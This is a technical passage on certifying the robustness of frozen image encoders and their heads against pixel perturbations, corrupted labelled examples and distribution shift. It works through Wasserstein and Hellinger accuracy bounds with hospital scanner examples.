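S, the encoder's sensitivity score, is the farthest an allowed change can move an image's embedding, averaged over n images. ‖W‖ is the length of the head's longest weight vector, and B is the largest possible loss. C limits how fast the loss changes with the head's scores, and equals 2 for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the limited number of images.

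The sensitivity score needs no labels, so anyone can estimate it before training a head. Nern and colleagues estimated it for two encoders trained on deliberately altered images, one using CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other using ImageNet. They then trained linear heads to recognise objects (CIFAR-10), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and landscapes (Intel Image). The attacks changed each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and up to 1 step for the ImageNet encoder.

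| Encoder and task | Sensitivity score | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that met the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 encoder, objects | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 encoder, clothes | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 encoder, landscapes | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet encoder, objects | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet encoder, clothes | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
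| ImageNet encoder, landscapes | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the margin condition kept its prediction under attack, as the theorem implies. Many others did too, so the condition is conservative. These results aren't certificates, because an attack may miss the largest possible movement. A certificate needs an upper limit on the movement, such as the one randomized smoothing provides.

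The bound on the loss is looser still. For the CIFAR-100 encoder and the object task, the longest weight vector had length 4.4, so the first term alone allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74. The bound is close to vacuous, since guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Penalising large weights reduced the longest vector to 2.1 and the measured rise to 0.46. But shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves every margin unchanged, so a smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean that more predictions are safe.

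The score is more useful as a warning that a head may lose accuracy under attack. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on landscapes and 15.7 on CIFAR-10's objects. Under attack, the landscape head kept most of its accuracy, while the object head lost nearly all of it. Ordinary accuracy could not have predicted this difference because it was about the same for both.

Part of the problem was enlarging CIFAR-10's images from 32 to 256 pixels across. Enlarging them only to 128 pixels raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 57% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 86%. The score was still high, at 12.7.

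A more controlled test added zoom blur to CIFAR-100 images and trained a new head at each blur strength. As the blur increased from none to the strongest level, the CIFAR-100 encoder's score rose from 0.84 to 1.20. Ordinary accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points, but accuracy under attack fell by 11.3. Noise had a similar but weaker effect.

Some encoder bounds don't weaken under distribution shift. The smoothing bound from Pautov and colleagues, which limits the average embedding's movement to 0.8/σ per unit of change in the input, is the same for every image. But a shift can still reduce the margins by moving average embeddings closer to a head's decision boundary.

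### Certifying a head without seeing the encoder

In REaaS, a company runs the encoder and its clients train the heads. The company offers one interface that returns an image's embedding and another that converts a distance in the embedding space into a certified radius for the image.

A client with a linear head uses the margin as this distance. For other heads, the client can find the distance with a verification tool or by adding random noise to the embedding, which takes no further queries.

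The second interface finds the radius by repeated halving. It starts with a range from 0 to 10, tests the midpoint, and keeps the upper or lower half depending on the result. To test a radius, it encloses the encoder's outputs between linear functions, which give a lower limit L_i and an upper limit U_i on the change in each number of the embedding. The whole embedding can then move by at most

√( Σ max(L_i², U_i²) )

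For example, if one number can change by −0.10 to 0.20 and another by −0.15 to 0.10, the embedding moves by at most √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25. A client whose head tolerates a movement of 0.30 can use the radius being tested, and the search then tries a larger one.

Without the second interface, a client could still apply randomized smoothing to the encoder and head together, but Qu and colleagues needed 100,000 queries per test image to do this, compared with two for REaaS. REaaS also cut the company's computing time per image from about 74 seconds to one.

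The guarantee depends heavily on how the company trained the encoder. Qu and colleagues trained small encoders on Tiny ImageNet and measured the average certified radius on three other tasks. All the REaaS rows below use heads smoothed with noise.

| Method | Objects (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | Objects (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the whole system, ordinary encoder | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |
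| REaaS, ordinary encoder | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| REaaS, encoder trained to resist attacks | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| REaaS, encoder trained with a stretching penalty | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |

With an ordinary encoder, REaaS saves queries but certifies almost nothing. Training the encoder with the stretching penalty lets REaaS certify more. Each layer can enlarge a change in its input by at most some factor, called its spectral norm, and the whole encoder can enlarge a change by at most the product of these factors. For ten layers, this limit is about 58 times if each factor is 1.5, and 2.6 times if each is 1.1. The penalty reduces the product, but too strong a penalty also reduces ordinary accuracy.

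A company that already has a large encoder can't easily use this method, because it would have to retrain the encoder, and the computation needed for the linear limits grows with the cube of the widest layer's width. The images in these experiments were only 32 pixels across when they reached the encoder. The company could instead return smoothed embeddings, for which a margin is converted to a certified radius by division. With σ = 0.5, a margin of 0.48 becomes a certified radius of 0.48 / 1.6 = 0.30.

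### Embeddings that no head can separate

A low certified radius may mean only that a proof was too loose. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) instead proves that some failures are unavoidable for any head.

They look for collisions. Suppose u and v are images from different classes. If one small change to u and another to v give them the same embedding, no head can classify both altered images correctly. Their example is an encoder that replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do between layers. Take u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5):

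- Changing u to (4, 0) is a movement of size 5, and its embedding is (4, 0).
- Changing v to (4, −5) is also a movement of size 5, and its embedding is also (4, 0).

The encoder has made the classes easier to confuse, since without it each of the two inputs would have to change by about 6.0 to reach their midpoint.

Collisions also give a lower bound on the error rate for a whole dataset. If 200 test images include 30 colliding pairs that share no images, any head must get at least 30 of the 200 wrong in the worst case, or 15%. Bhagoji and colleagues use a more general calculation that allows one image to collide with several others. If their search misses some collisions, the bound is weaker but still valid.

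In tests of small networks on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, layers with fewer outputs than inputs lowered the best achievable robustness, and so did replacing negative numbers with zero. Narrower networks did worse overall. Training on altered images helped, but larger alterations did not always make the layers more robust.

The method doesn't yet work for networks with attention layers, which rules out vision transformers and therefore many current encoders. It also counts only exact collisions, but a real head can fail to distinguish two embeddings that are very close, even though an ideal head could.

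### When some of the labelled examples are wrong

So far, the head has been fixed and the input has changed. Predictions on a new task can also go wrong if the examples used to build the head are corrupted or mislabelled. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* introduces LeFCert, which guarantees a prediction even if someone replaces up to T of the labelled examples with anything. The guarantee requires the test image to be unaltered.

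LeFCert measures the distances from the test image's embedding to the examples of each class, discards the M smallest and M largest, and adds up the rest. The class with the smallest total wins. Suppose there are two classes with five examples each, and M = 2, so only the middle distance counts:

- Pneumonia: 0.2, 0.3, **0.4**, 0.5, 0.9
- Healthy: 0.6, 0.7, **0.8**, 0.9, 1.0

The prediction is pneumonia. Corrupting one pneumonia example can raise that class's middle distance to no more than 0.5, and corrupting one healthy example can lower the healthy class's middle distance to no less than 0.7. Neither change alters the prediction, so it is certified for one corrupted example. It is not certified for two, because corrupting two pneumonia examples could raise the pneumonia class's middle distance to 0.9, above the healthy class's 0.8. The paper's theorem sorts the distances from largest to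 smallest, but its formulas are correct only if they are sorted from smallest to largest.

The full method adds a term based on the embedding of the class's name, which corrupted images can't alter. The table shows certified accuracy with CLIP on tasks with five classes and ten examples per class. FCert is an earlier method that uses only the images.

| Dataset | FCert, none corrupted | LeFCert, none corrupted | FCert, up to 3 corrupted | LeFCert, up to 3 corrupted |
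|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | 88% | 98% | 72% | 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet (photographs) | 92% | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 96% | 96% | 66% | 84% |

With five corrupted examples, certified accuracy was zero for both methods, because those five could make up half of one class. Each figure comes from only 50 test images. Even if those images were drawn independently, a 95% lower confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality would be 17 percentage points below the measured figure.

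The guarantee is stronger when the same set of corrupted examples must be used for every test image. With four corrupted examples, counting how many predictions a single set could change raised certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet from 71% to 85%.

Another version uses smoothing and a denoiser to tolerate more corrupted examples, as long as each one changes only slightly. It certified 48% of Tiered-ImageNet images with seven corrupted examples, but the allowed change was a Euclidean distance of 0.1. Brightening a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level changes it about fifteen times as much. This version doesn't protect a hospital against wrong labels. The basic version does, but swapping two patients' labels counts as two corrupted examples.

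### A true certificate for a wrong answer

Suppose the hospital now replaces its scanner but keeps the same encoder and head. It needs to know whether certificates for the new images are valid, how often the system can issue one, and whether the certified predictions are correct.

Certificates that the hospital computes from the new images are valid, because the proofs for randomized smoothing hold for any image, whether or not it resembles the training data. But certificates for old images don't carry over to new ones, because each covers only small changes to a single image. Statements about a population, such as "the system certifies 80% of our X-rays", don't carry over either.

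A certificate can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a patient has pneumonia and the hospital smooths its classifier with σ = 0.5. With the old scanner, the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of the image as pneumonia, which gives a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 0.64. The new scanner produces darker images, and the classifier now labels 95% of the copies as healthy, which raises the radius to 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.82. The new certificate is just as valid and covers larger changes to the image, but it guarantees only that the wrong diagnosis will stay the same under those changes.

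The number of certificates may not reveal the problem. In this invented example, the hospital certifies 1,000 X-rays from each scanner:

| Scanner | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 760 |
| New | 780 | 600 |

Without labels, the hospital sees only a fall from 80% to 78%. Certified accuracy falls from 76% to 60%.

### Certified classifiers on corrupted images

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) trained smoothed classifiers on clean photographs with added noise, then computed certificates for images with common types of corruption. The table shows the average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as zero.

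| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.208 | 0.385 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow | 0.301 | 0.131 | 0.155 |

On ImageNet, weather and lighting changes reduced the average radius by 74%. Noise reduced it less, probably because the networks had been trained on noisy images. Random noise consists mostly of fine detail, so training on it does little to make a network robust to changes that vary smoothly across an image, such as fog.

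An average radius depends on both how many images the classifier gets right and how large the radii are for those images. A value of 0.3 could mean that the classifier gets every image right with a radius of 0.3, or that it gets half of them right with a radius of 0.6 and the other half wrong. So these figures don't show whether fog mainly shrinks certificates or mainly causes errors. The certificates for foggy images cover only further small changes to pixels, not the fog itself.

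Sun and colleagues then trained networks on images with randomly altered coarse and fine patterns, and penalised predictions that differed between altered copies of the same image. The average radius over all the damaged ImageNet photographs rose from 0.256 to 0.399. Most of the gain came from the penalty, since training with it and noise alone gave 0.395. Even the best network's average radius was 47% lower on damaged photographs than on undamaged ones.

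### Unseen styles and an unseen hospital

The loss can be much smaller for other shifts. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained smoothed classifiers on three of the four image styles in the PACS dataset (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and certified them on the fourth. The average certified radius for pixel changes was about 6% lower on the unseen style. A vision transformer had larger radii on unseen styles than an older type of network.

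Visual difference from the training images was a poor predictor of the loss. Photographs were the furthest from the other three styles by a standard measure of visual distance. But when photographs were the unseen style, the average radius for shifts in position was higher than on the training styles. The networks had probably started from weights trained on ImageNet, so photographs may have been the style most similar to the data they had already been trained on.

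Alhamoud and colleagues trained classifiers on tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital. Certified accuracy against pixel changes dropped about four times as much as it had on PACS.

They also trained networks on deliberately altered tissue images, without smoothing. Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.3% at the training hospitals to 91.4% at the new one, while accuracy under attack fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. As with the ImageNet encoder, testing only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of the decline.

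Both studies trained whole classifiers instead of heads on frozen encoders and used models that are now old, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current encoders. The gap between ordinary accuracy and robustness is still a good reason to measure both at each new site.

### When the denoiser causes the shift

A certified system can also create a shift inside itself. Denoised smoothing passes denoised images to a network that has trained only on clean ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the difference between the denoised image and the clean one to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. If ε is the noise that was added, before scaling by σ, and ε̂ is the estimate, then

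denoised image = clean image + σ · (ε − ε̂)

If σ is 0.5 and the estimate for one pixel is off by 0.2, that pixel is 0.1 too bright or too dark. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, denoised images differed more from the originals as σ increased, by both Euclidean distance and a measure of visual similarity.

Like other denoising errors, these can shrink the certified radius or change the prediction, but they can't make the certificate false.

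The proposed remedy trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. For each training image, the method draws random noise, adjusts it step by step to maximize the classifier's error on the denoised image, and then trains the classifier on that denoised image. This improved certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Training a frozen encoder to reduce the mismatch changes its weights and invalidates any existing certificates. A user could instead train only the head on embeddings of denoised images, which leaves the encoder unchanged but can't restore details that the denoiser or encoder has removed. Images from a new scanner may worsen the mismatch, because a denoiser trained on other images may estimate their noise less accurately.

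### Checking a new site with a small labelled sample

A hospital can measure the combined effect of all these problems by certifying a random sample of images from the new scanner and asking specialists to label them. Suppose the sample has 200 images, and the system certifies 150 of them at a radius of 0.25 but classifies only 130 of those correctly. The system has then certified 75% of the sample, 87% of its certified predictions are correct, and its certified accuracy is 65%.

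With n = 200, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 8.7 percentage points. Setting aside the small chance that individual certificates are false, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that at least 56% of images from this scanner will get a correct prediction that no pixel change smaller than 0.25 can alter. If the scanner's settings or the mix of patients change, the hospital needs a new sample.

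## Bounding average accuracy over a range of shifted distributions

A distributional certificate gives a minimum accuracy for every population within a stated distance of the tested one, including populations nobody has sampled yet. A labelled sample from a new scanner gives the accuracy on that scanner only, and only after the hospital has installed it. The certified minimum depends heavily on how one measures distance, and the two measures below miss almost opposite kinds of shift.

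### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that the members of one must move to turn it into the other. If half of a hospital's X-rays stay the same and the other half each change by 0.2, the distance between the original and changed sets is at most 0.1. A limit on this distance applies to the average change, so some images can change a lot if others change little. The earlier certificates for single images set the same limit for every image.

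Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, proved a bound for any system that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each input before classifying it. The proof has three steps:

1. Match each old image with a new one so that the average distance between matched images is at most ε. A Wasserstein distance of ε means that such a matching exists.
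2. Compare the two images in a pair, which are a distance d apart. Their noisy copies form two overlapping clouds, and the chance of a correct answer can differ only because of the parts that don't overlap. It therefore differs by at most the total variation between the clouds, ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.
3. Average over all the pairs. The curve ψ flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance.

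Together, these steps give

new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − ψ(ε)

With σ = 0.5 and a shift of 0.1, an accuracy of 0.90 falls by at most 2Φ(0.1) − 1 ≈ 0.08, which guarantees an accuracy of about 0.82.

This bound is nearly tight. Suppose a system always classifies 80% of images correctly and classifies half of the noisy copies of the other 20% correctly, for an accuracy of 0.90. A shift that moves each image in the second group by 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged has an average size of 0.1 and can lower the accuracy to 0.83.

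#### Why one noisy copy is enough

Certifying a single image takes thousands of noisy copies, because the certificate depends on the share of that image's copies that get each answer. The certificate here concerns accuracy averaged over both images and noise, which can be estimated by the fraction of correct answers on one noisy copy of each test image. The deployed system also needs only one copy per input, so it runs about as fast as an ordinary classifier. But its answers are random, so the same X-ray could get a different diagnosis on a second run, and the certificate does not guarantee a correct diagnosis for any particular patient.

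The old accuracy is itself an estimate. If the 0.90 came from 1,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality lowers the bound by another 0.039, to 0.78, at 95% confidence. Kumar and colleagues used a tighter method for proportions, at 99.9% confidence, and needed about 25 seconds for 100,000 samples. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, has 10,000 test images, so the samples presumably included several noisy copies of each. Extra copies reduce the uncertainty from the noise but add no information about images outside the test set.

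#### Why labels must stay the same

The theorem sets the distance between two examples to infinity if their labels differ. Without this condition, a shift of zero distance could relabel a healthy patient as ill, and no accuracy bound could hold.

This rules out label shift as well as concept shift. If an outbreak raises the share of pneumonia patients from 10% to 30%, any matching must pair some healthy patients with ill ones, so the distance is infinite. The same happens under covariate shift if the hospital starts to see older patients, who are more likely to have pneumonia. The bound is better suited to a change of scanner, because the patients and their diagnoses stay the same while the images change.

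A hospital can partly avoid this problem by certifying each class separately. If the guaranteed accuracy is 0.82 for pneumonia patients and 0.85 for healthy ones, average accuracy is at least 0.82 for any mix of the two.

#### Colour, hue and brightness

Kumar and colleagues applied the theorem to CIFAR-10 photographs, measuring distance by the settings of a named change instead of by pixels. The changes must be additive, as in the earlier per-image certificates for named changes. To avoid the clipping problem, they rescaled each image so that its largest value was 1.

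- **Hue.** The system rotates all the hues in an image by a random angle from the full circle. An earlier hue shift then makes no difference to what the classifier receives, so ψ is zero. The certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.
- **Colour balance.** The system keeps one of the red, green and blue channels at random, rescales it, and sets the others to zero. The result doesn't depend on the original balance, and the certified accuracy was 87.1% at any distance. With Gaussian noise instead, the guarantee falls as the shift grows. At σ = 10, one of the noise levels tested, doubling one channel's intensity costs 4 percentage points.
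- **Brightness and saturation.** The system draws the settings uniformly between 0 and a, which gives ψ(ε) = ε/a. With a = 12, each unit of average shift costs 8.3 points. One unit of brightness adds the image's mean brightness to every pixel before rescaling.

The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under random shifts of the same size. But the two constant guarantees work by keeping colour information out of the classifier's input. This does little harm when the task is to recognise a truck, but it would be a poor choice for a task that depends on the colour of a tissue stain.

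These distances are also infinite for any change outside the named family, so there is no guarantee for a new camera that alters the colour balance and adds a little blur. Pixel distance covers every kind of change, but it has the same weakness as in the earlier pixel certificates. With σ = 0.5, brightening every 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level reduces a guarantee of 90% to 3%.

### Using a network's own sensitivity

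Bounds for systems without added noise usually rely on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the loss can rise per unit change in the input. The average loss then rises by at most L · ε. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes this approach, computing L from the weights or with a verification tool.

For deep networks, L is often very large. The limit for the ten-layer network in the earlier example was about 58. If the loss rises by at most one for each unit of change in the network's output, an average shift of 0.1 could raise the loss by up to 5.8, so the bound is vacuous for a loss that runs from 0 to 1. With added noise of σ = 0.5, accuracy falls by at most 0.8 per unit of shift, regardless of the network's size.

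Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the straight line L · ε with a curve. For each distance t, Chu finds the largest rise in loss from moving any test input by up to t, then draws the lowest concave curve above those values. The average loss can rise by at most the curve's height at ε, for the same reason as in the third step of the noise proof. In a regression experiment, a computable version of this bound was tighter than the Lipschitz bound. Chu also warns that estimates based on the loss's gradient hold only as the shift approaches zero and are not true upper bounds.

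The curve is less useful for bounding accuracy. If a single correctly classified image lies 0.01 from the decision boundary, moving it that far raises its loss from 0 to 1, so the curve reaches 1 at a distance of 0.01 and the bound is vacuous from there on.

### Hellinger distance

Hellinger distance ignores how far apart two images are and compares only how often each one occurs. If p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of an example z (an image with its label) before and after the shift, then

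H² = 1 − Σ √( p(z) · q(z) )

H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) derived a bound that needs only the mean and variance of the loss on the tested distribution P and a known maximum for the loss. The bound treats the network as a black box, so it applies to a frozen encoder with a trained head without added noise or retraining.

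The argument represents each distribution as a vector of the square roots of its probabilities. This gives a vector u for P and a vector v for the shifted distribution Q, both of length 1, with inner product a = 1 − H². Let f be 1 when the system is right and 0 when it is wrong, with mean m and standard deviation s under P. Multiplying each entry of u by the corresponding value of f gives a third vector, fu.

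A Gram matrix lists all the inner products of a set of vectors, and its determinant is never negative. For u, v and fu, the only unknown entry is x, the inner product of v and fu. The determinant is a quadratic in x, so requiring it to be at least zero confines x to an interval whose lower end is

x ≥ a·m − s·√(1 − a²)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also says that x² is at most m times the accuracy under Q. As long as the lower limit on x is positive, combining the two gives

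accuracy under Q ≥ (a·m − s·√(1 − a²))² / m

With 10% error, m is 0.9 and s is 0.3. At a distance of 0.1, a is 0.99, so x is at least 0.849 and the accuracy is at least 0.849² / 0.9 ≈ 0.80. The error is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 20%.

A real shift can reach this ceiling. If the patients the system gets wrong become twice as common, and nothing else changes, the error rises from 10% to 20% and the Hellinger distance is almost exactly 0.1. So no better bound is possible from the error rate and the distance alone. The ceiling rises quickly with distance:

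| Hellinger distance | Ceiling if the error was 1% | Ceiling if the error was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 32.4% |
| 0.3 | 25.4% | 46.4% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 74.8% |

For a task with two equally common classes, a system with 10% error before the shift has no useful guarantee beyond a distance of about 0.32, where the upper bound on its error reaches 50%, the error rate expected from guessing.

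The same formula covers any loss between 0 and M if f is M minus the loss. The bound then depends on the variance of the loss as well as its mean. If the mean loss is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.1 can raise it to at most 0.20 when the standard deviation is 0.3, and to at most 0.15 when it is 0.1. The method also works for AUC. If the images of each class shift by at most 0.1, an AUC of 0.95 stays above 0.83.

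Sampling error raises the ceilings on error. If the 10% error was measured on 1,000 test images, the true rate could be up to 13.9% at 95% confidence, so the ceiling at a distance of 0.1 rises from 20% to 25%.

#### Results on images and text

Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for four existing architectures: EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, BERT on Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate. All four error bounds were non-vacuous, and they describe the ImageNet bound as the first non-vacuous one at that scale. The text test sets contained 2,000 Yelp reviews and 10,000 SNLI pairs. With samples of these sizes, Hoeffding's inequality alone adds about 3.6 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively, to the error bound before any shift.

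They then generated 100,000 random label shifts for CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out classes, removing them, or adding unseen ones. The measured errors stayed well within the bounds. Random shifts rarely produce the worst case, and the certificate also covers shifts that change much besides label frequencies.

The bound was much tighter in a test on coloured digits. The classifier had learned to rely on colour, and the shift mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a classifier is always right on the original data and always wrong on the new data, the bound equals the true error at every mixture. The measured results were also close to the bound.

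In a small synthetic comparison, two Lipschitz-type Wasserstein bounds became looser as the network grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. This stability is an advantage for large encoders, although the experiment used networks with only a few neurons per layer.

### Applying the Hellinger bound to embeddings

A head's loss depends only on the embedding and the label. Weber and colleagues state their theorem for a generic input space, so it also applies to the distribution of embedding–label pairs. The error rate is the same as on raw inputs, and the distance between the original and shifted distributions is never larger.

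To see why, suppose the encoder gives two images with the same label the same embedding. Their probabilities are p₁ and p₂ before the shift, and q₁ and q₂ after it. Merging them can only increase the overlap between the distributions, because

√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) ≤ √( (p₁ + p₂)(q₁ + q₂) )

For example, suppose the two images make up 40% and 10% of the data before the shift and 10% and 40% after it, while everything else stays the same. The distance between the raw distributions is 0.32. The images' shared embedding makes up 50% of the data both before and after the shift, so the distance between the embedding distributions is zero. If an encoder gives every image a different embedding, the two distances are equal.

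The comparison must include labels as well as embeddings. The earlier encoder gave always-ill and always-healthy X-rays the same embedding. If the ill type grows from 50% to 90% of the total, the distribution of embeddings doesn't change, so the distance between embeddings alone is zero. With labels included, the distance is 0.32, and the error of a head that calls all these patients ill, or all of them healthy, can change by 40 points. Measuring the distance from unlabelled embeddings is therefore safe only if the probability of each label given the embedding stays fixed.

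One could continue merging, from embeddings to the head's predictions and then to whether each prediction is right or wrong. The distance shrinks at each step, but at the last step it just restates the change in accuracy, so computing it requires already knowing the change that the certificate was meant to bound.

### Distributions that do not overlap

Suppose a detector fault changes one pixel by 0.1 on average, to values that never occurred there in the old images. No old image can then match a new one exactly, so the Hellinger distance is 1, even though the images look the same. The table compares this fault with the pneumonia outbreak, assuming 90% accuracy before the shift and, for the Wasserstein bound, noise of σ = 0.5.

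| Change | Wasserstein distance | Guaranteed accuracy | Hellinger distance | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty pixel | 0.1 | 82% | 1 | none |
| Pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% | infinite | none | 0.18 | 70% |

The 70% is the true accuracy in the worst case, a system that calls every patient healthy.

An encoder removes the first problem only if it ignores the faulty pixel completely. Low sensitivity to the pixel is enough for a Wasserstein bound but not for a Hellinger bound, because the embedding distributions may still not overlap if the pixel moves every embedding by even a tiny amount.

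Probes show how serious this is in practice. If a probe identifies which of two equally common sites an embedding came from with accuracy A, the total variation between the sites is at least t = 2A − 1, apart from sampling error, and

H ≥ √( 1 − √(1 − t²) )

In the pathology tests by Grisi and colleagues, a probe on Virchow2's embeddings identified the hospital 95.7% of the time, so the Hellinger distance between the hospitals' embeddings is at least 0.77. Even for a head with a 1.2% error rate at the first hospital, the certified upper bound on error at the second would be at least 91%. The distance was at least 0.65 for all 20 encoders in the study. A Hellinger certificate may be useful for a modest change in the mix of patients, but the hospital is too easy to identify from these embeddings for the certificate to cover a move from one hospital to another.

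The certificate is more useful when only some of the data changes, although simple arithmetic can give a tighter bound. If a new scanner supplies 10% of the images, none of them resemble the old ones, and the other 90% are unchanged, the Hellinger distance is 0.23. For a system with 10% error on the original data, the certificate then limits the error to 36%. But even if the system gets every new image wrong, its error can't exceed 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%.

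### Choosing the radius before deployment

The proofs bound average accuracy for shifts within a given radius, but they don't establish whether the new site lies inside it. If it lies outside, the guarantee doesn't apply. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* verifies the network's sensitivity but lists the size of the shift as an assumption.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for training methods. A small radius may exclude the real deployment site, while a large one makes the method too conservative. Their analysis favours a method that protects against every distribution within a set radius when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. A method that instead limits how fast the loss grows with distance can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated.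 They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

A developer could estimate the radius from past sites by measuring the distance from a reference scanner to five others and using the largest. But even if the next scanner is a random draw from the same pool, there is a one-in-six chance that it will be further away than all five. That figure doesn't apply to a scanner that uses new technology, because it isn't a draw from that pool.

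Publishing the whole curve of guaranteed accuracy against distance is more honest, as is working backwards from the accuracy a hospital needs. If the hospital needs at least 80% and the system starts at 90%, the Wasserstein bound with σ = 0.5 guarantees enough accuracy for shifts up to 0.126, and the Hellinger bound does so up to 0.1. The hospital can then ask whether a shift of that size is plausible, but it still needs a way to measure one.

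### Estimating distance in many dimensions

Estimating either distance from samples is difficult. A finite sample has a Hellinger distance of 1 from any continuous distribution, including the one it came from, so comparing two samples directly is useless. Weber and colleagues describe estimating Hellinger distance for realistic data as largely an open problem.

Wasserstein distance behaves better, but the typical distance between a sample of size n and its population shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d above 2. Halving that distance takes 1,024 times as much data in 10 dimensions, and about 10^1233 times as much in the 4,096 dimensions of a DINOv3-7B embedding. Chu's certificate has the same rate because its radius is centred on the test sample and must be large enough to reach the real population. The noise bound from Kumar and colleagues centres its radius on the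 population itself, so its only sampling error is in the accuracy estimate. That error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions. The slower rate affects this bound only when someone tries to measure the radius from data.

Paired samples avoid the problem, because any matching gives an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. A pathology laboratory can scan the same slides on its old and new machines and average the distance between each slide's two embeddings. The noise theorem also applies to embeddings if the system adds the noise to them, which it can do without changing the frozen encoder.

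Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and move by 0.1 on average, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.995. Two embeddings can be at most 2 apart, so with 200 pairs Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.17 to the measured average distance at 95% confidence. If accuracy is 90% under noise with σ = 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy is 68% with 200 pairs and 78% with 2,000. These figures ignore sampling error in the 90% accuracy and hold only if the paired slides represent the patients the laboratory will see. Collecting the pairs also requires the new machine, so the guarantee can be computed just before deployment but not for unknown equipment. Once unlabelled images from the site are available, other bounds can use them as well.

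High dimensions also make distances large. Imagine 4,096 independent, normally distributed features, each of which shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. Weber and colleagues give the Hellinger distance for such a shift of total size δ, in standard deviations, as

H = √( 1 − e^(−δ²/8) )

Here δ is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, so H is 0.997 and there is no guarantee. Keeping H at 0.1 would require each feature to shift by less than half a per cent of its standard deviation.

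### General and directional bounds

Most of those 4,096 small shifts may not affect a particular head. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) measures how much ignoring irrelevant directions can improve a bound. The paper applies a study's findings to a different population, such as using tests of a therapy in city hospitals to estimate its effect on patients in a rural region. It certifies an interval that contains the true answer for every population within a given radius.

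Their general certificate allows for a shift's most damaging effect on any combination of the outcomes, while their directional certificate counts only its effect on the one average of interest. They call an interval vacuous if it is at least ten times as wide as the typical size of the answer, a generous standard. On three synthetic benchmarks and one from ecology, the directional interval was several times narrower where neither was vacuous, and in some cases only the general interval was vacuous.

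The intervals contained the true answer when the radius was large enough to cover the actual shift. This supports the proofs but doesn't show how to choose a radius for an unseen site. The experiments also used linear causal models with only a few variables, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to encoders.

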